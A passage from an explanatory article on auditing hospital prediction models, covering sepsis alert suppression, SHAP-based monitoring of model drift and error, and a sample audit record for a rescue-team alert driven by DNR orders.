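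A model can also withhold a score. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model that marks a patient as "indeterminate" when the data look too unlike its training data. They say this reduced false alarms by 75% in earlier work. The method helps avoid scoring unfamiliar patients, but it won't catch a spurious driver that was common in the training data.

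#### Redefining the outcome or suppressing the alert

If the model learned from expected deaths, correcting the outcome is usually a better first step than deleting inputs that proxies could replace. The new outcome might count only deaths and transfers among patients who wanted rescue treatment. Someone has to check this definition against patient charts, and the model will have fewer events to train on.

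Suppression changes when staff receive alerts without changing the model. It suits an alert that is correct but tells the recipient nothing new, such as a sepsis warning to a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics. COMPOSER's alerts go to emergency nurses, who can answer that treatment or tests for sepsis are already in progress. A hospital could count these answers to see how many of its alerts are late, and then suppress the alert when orders for sepsis treatment or tests appear in the record.

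These answers also help to judge the benefit of the other alerts. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than the comparison group when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, and about 19 hours sooner when nurses said treatment was already in progress. So at least some of the faster treatment probably happened because patients were obviously ill, not because of the alert. Boussina and colleagues also found lower mortality from sepsis after the launch, but they note that a before-and-after study can't establish the cause.

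Suppression rules can fail because of how people use them. At City of Hope, the advance directive alert appeared before social workers had time to read a new patient's chart. Many dismissed it by choosing "I am not the assigned CSW" (clinical social worker), which silenced it for seven days. The hospital added an option to review the chart first, which silences it for only three hours. Even three hours could be too long for a deteriorating patient, so a suppression rule for a rescue alert should lapse if vital signs get worse.

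#### Keeping the driver

Sometimes the hospital should leave the model as it is. Duke's sepsis nurses may not know that a doctor has ordered antibiotics, so that input can be useful to them even though it wouldn't be useful to the doctor. The hospital should record why it kept the driver, who receives the alert, and what change would prompt it to review the decision. For example, if Duke began sending the same alerts to doctors, the reason for keeping the driver would no longer hold.

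### Monitoring the model after a correction

A corrected model can develop new faults when the hospital changes its software, drugs or staffing. The simplest SHAP-based monitoring tracks each input's average absolute SHAP value from month to month. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* does this for a model of surgical risk and also plots how the values of the three most important inputs change over time. Plotting the values helps explain the SHAP trend, since an input's average absolute SHAP value can rise just because more patients have it. For an alert audit, it would be more useful to track the share of alerts that disappear when the suspected driver is switched off.

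#### SHAP applied to the model's error

SHAP can also divide the model's error among its inputs. Instead of the score $f(x)$, the auditor explains a loss, which measures how far the prediction was from what happened:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \ell\bigl(y, f(x)\bigr) - \text{average loss over the background}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ is the patient's actual outcome. The average is the model's loss for this outcome if background patients supplied all the inputs. A negative value means the input made the prediction more accurate, and a positive value means the input made it less accurate.

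*Explainable AI for Trees* tested this on four years of data from two large hospitals. The model predicted how long procedures would take. The researchers trained it on the first year and ran it on the next three as though it were live. They then looked at three problems:

- They planted an error by exchanging the labels of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, once two-thirds of the data had gone by. The model's overall error showed no sign of this, because the two rooms handled only a small share of procedures. But the SHAP value for room 6 changed from negative to positive at the moment of the swap.
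- The input for general anaesthesia showed a brief spike in error, which nobody had planned. At one hospital, a broken link in the record system had stopped the software from filling in the type of anaesthesia, so the field was blank.
- The input for atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure to correct an irregular heartbeat, slowly went from helpful to harmful. The hospital had adopted new catheters and specialised staff, and the procedure had become faster than in the training data.

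Checking only whether the inputs have changed could miss the first problem. If staff used both rooms equally often, swapping the rooms' names would leave the totals the same.

This method is excellent for finding data-entry artefacts and drift, but it can make a spurious driver look helpful. In the DNR and lactate model, the loss can be measured as log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. For a patient with both inputs, the order's SHAP value for the loss is −1.60 if the patient dies and 0.74 if the patient survives. Since 73% of these patients die, the order reduces the loss by 0.97 on average. A monitoring plot would show the order as one of the model's most helpful inputs, even though the complaint is that it causes the model to page a rescue team for the wrong reason.

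An auditor therefore needs to monitor both the score and the error. The error can't be measured until outcomes are known, which may take a day for a ward alert and three months for City of Hope's model. Once alerts are live, a patient the team rescues will count as an error, so an input that works well may start to look harmful.

### What a usable audit record contains

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, found repeated calls for clear ownership, reporting, feedback and rules for retiring models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals do any of this. A hospital can at least use an audit record to name who is responsible and what they should watch for. The table shows a completed record for the 10,000 patients in the example, assuming the hospital chose to exclude comfort care and drop the DNR order.

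| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Page the rescue team about a patient who may need urgent treatment |
| Model and data | Version, threshold, dates, and the saved inputs and background patients |
| Suspected driver | DNR order, with a SHAP value of 2.34 in patients who also have a raised lactate |
| Chart review | The order recorded the patient's wishes and gave no sign of a change in condition |
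| Switching test | All 200 alerts disappeared without the order; all 200 also disappeared with a normal lactate |
| Subgroup test | No change in AUROC among patients with an order or among those without one |
| Retraining | AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.61; list the proxies checked and the results of the random removals |
| Remedy and its cost | Drop the order, exclude comfort care and lower the threshold; expect far more alerts and a lower positive predictive value |
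| Silent run | Dates, alerts per day, missed events, and any new leading drivers |
| Monitoring | Monthly switching tests for morphine and palliative consultations, plus SHAP values for the model's error |
| Owner and decision | Who approved the change, who reviews it, and when |
| Withdrawal rule | The results that would lead the hospital to turn the alert off |

The record should include suspected drivers that the tests didn't confirm, along with the alerts used to test them. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the hospital can run the same alerts through it in an afternoon and check whether any of those suspected drivers has become a real one.
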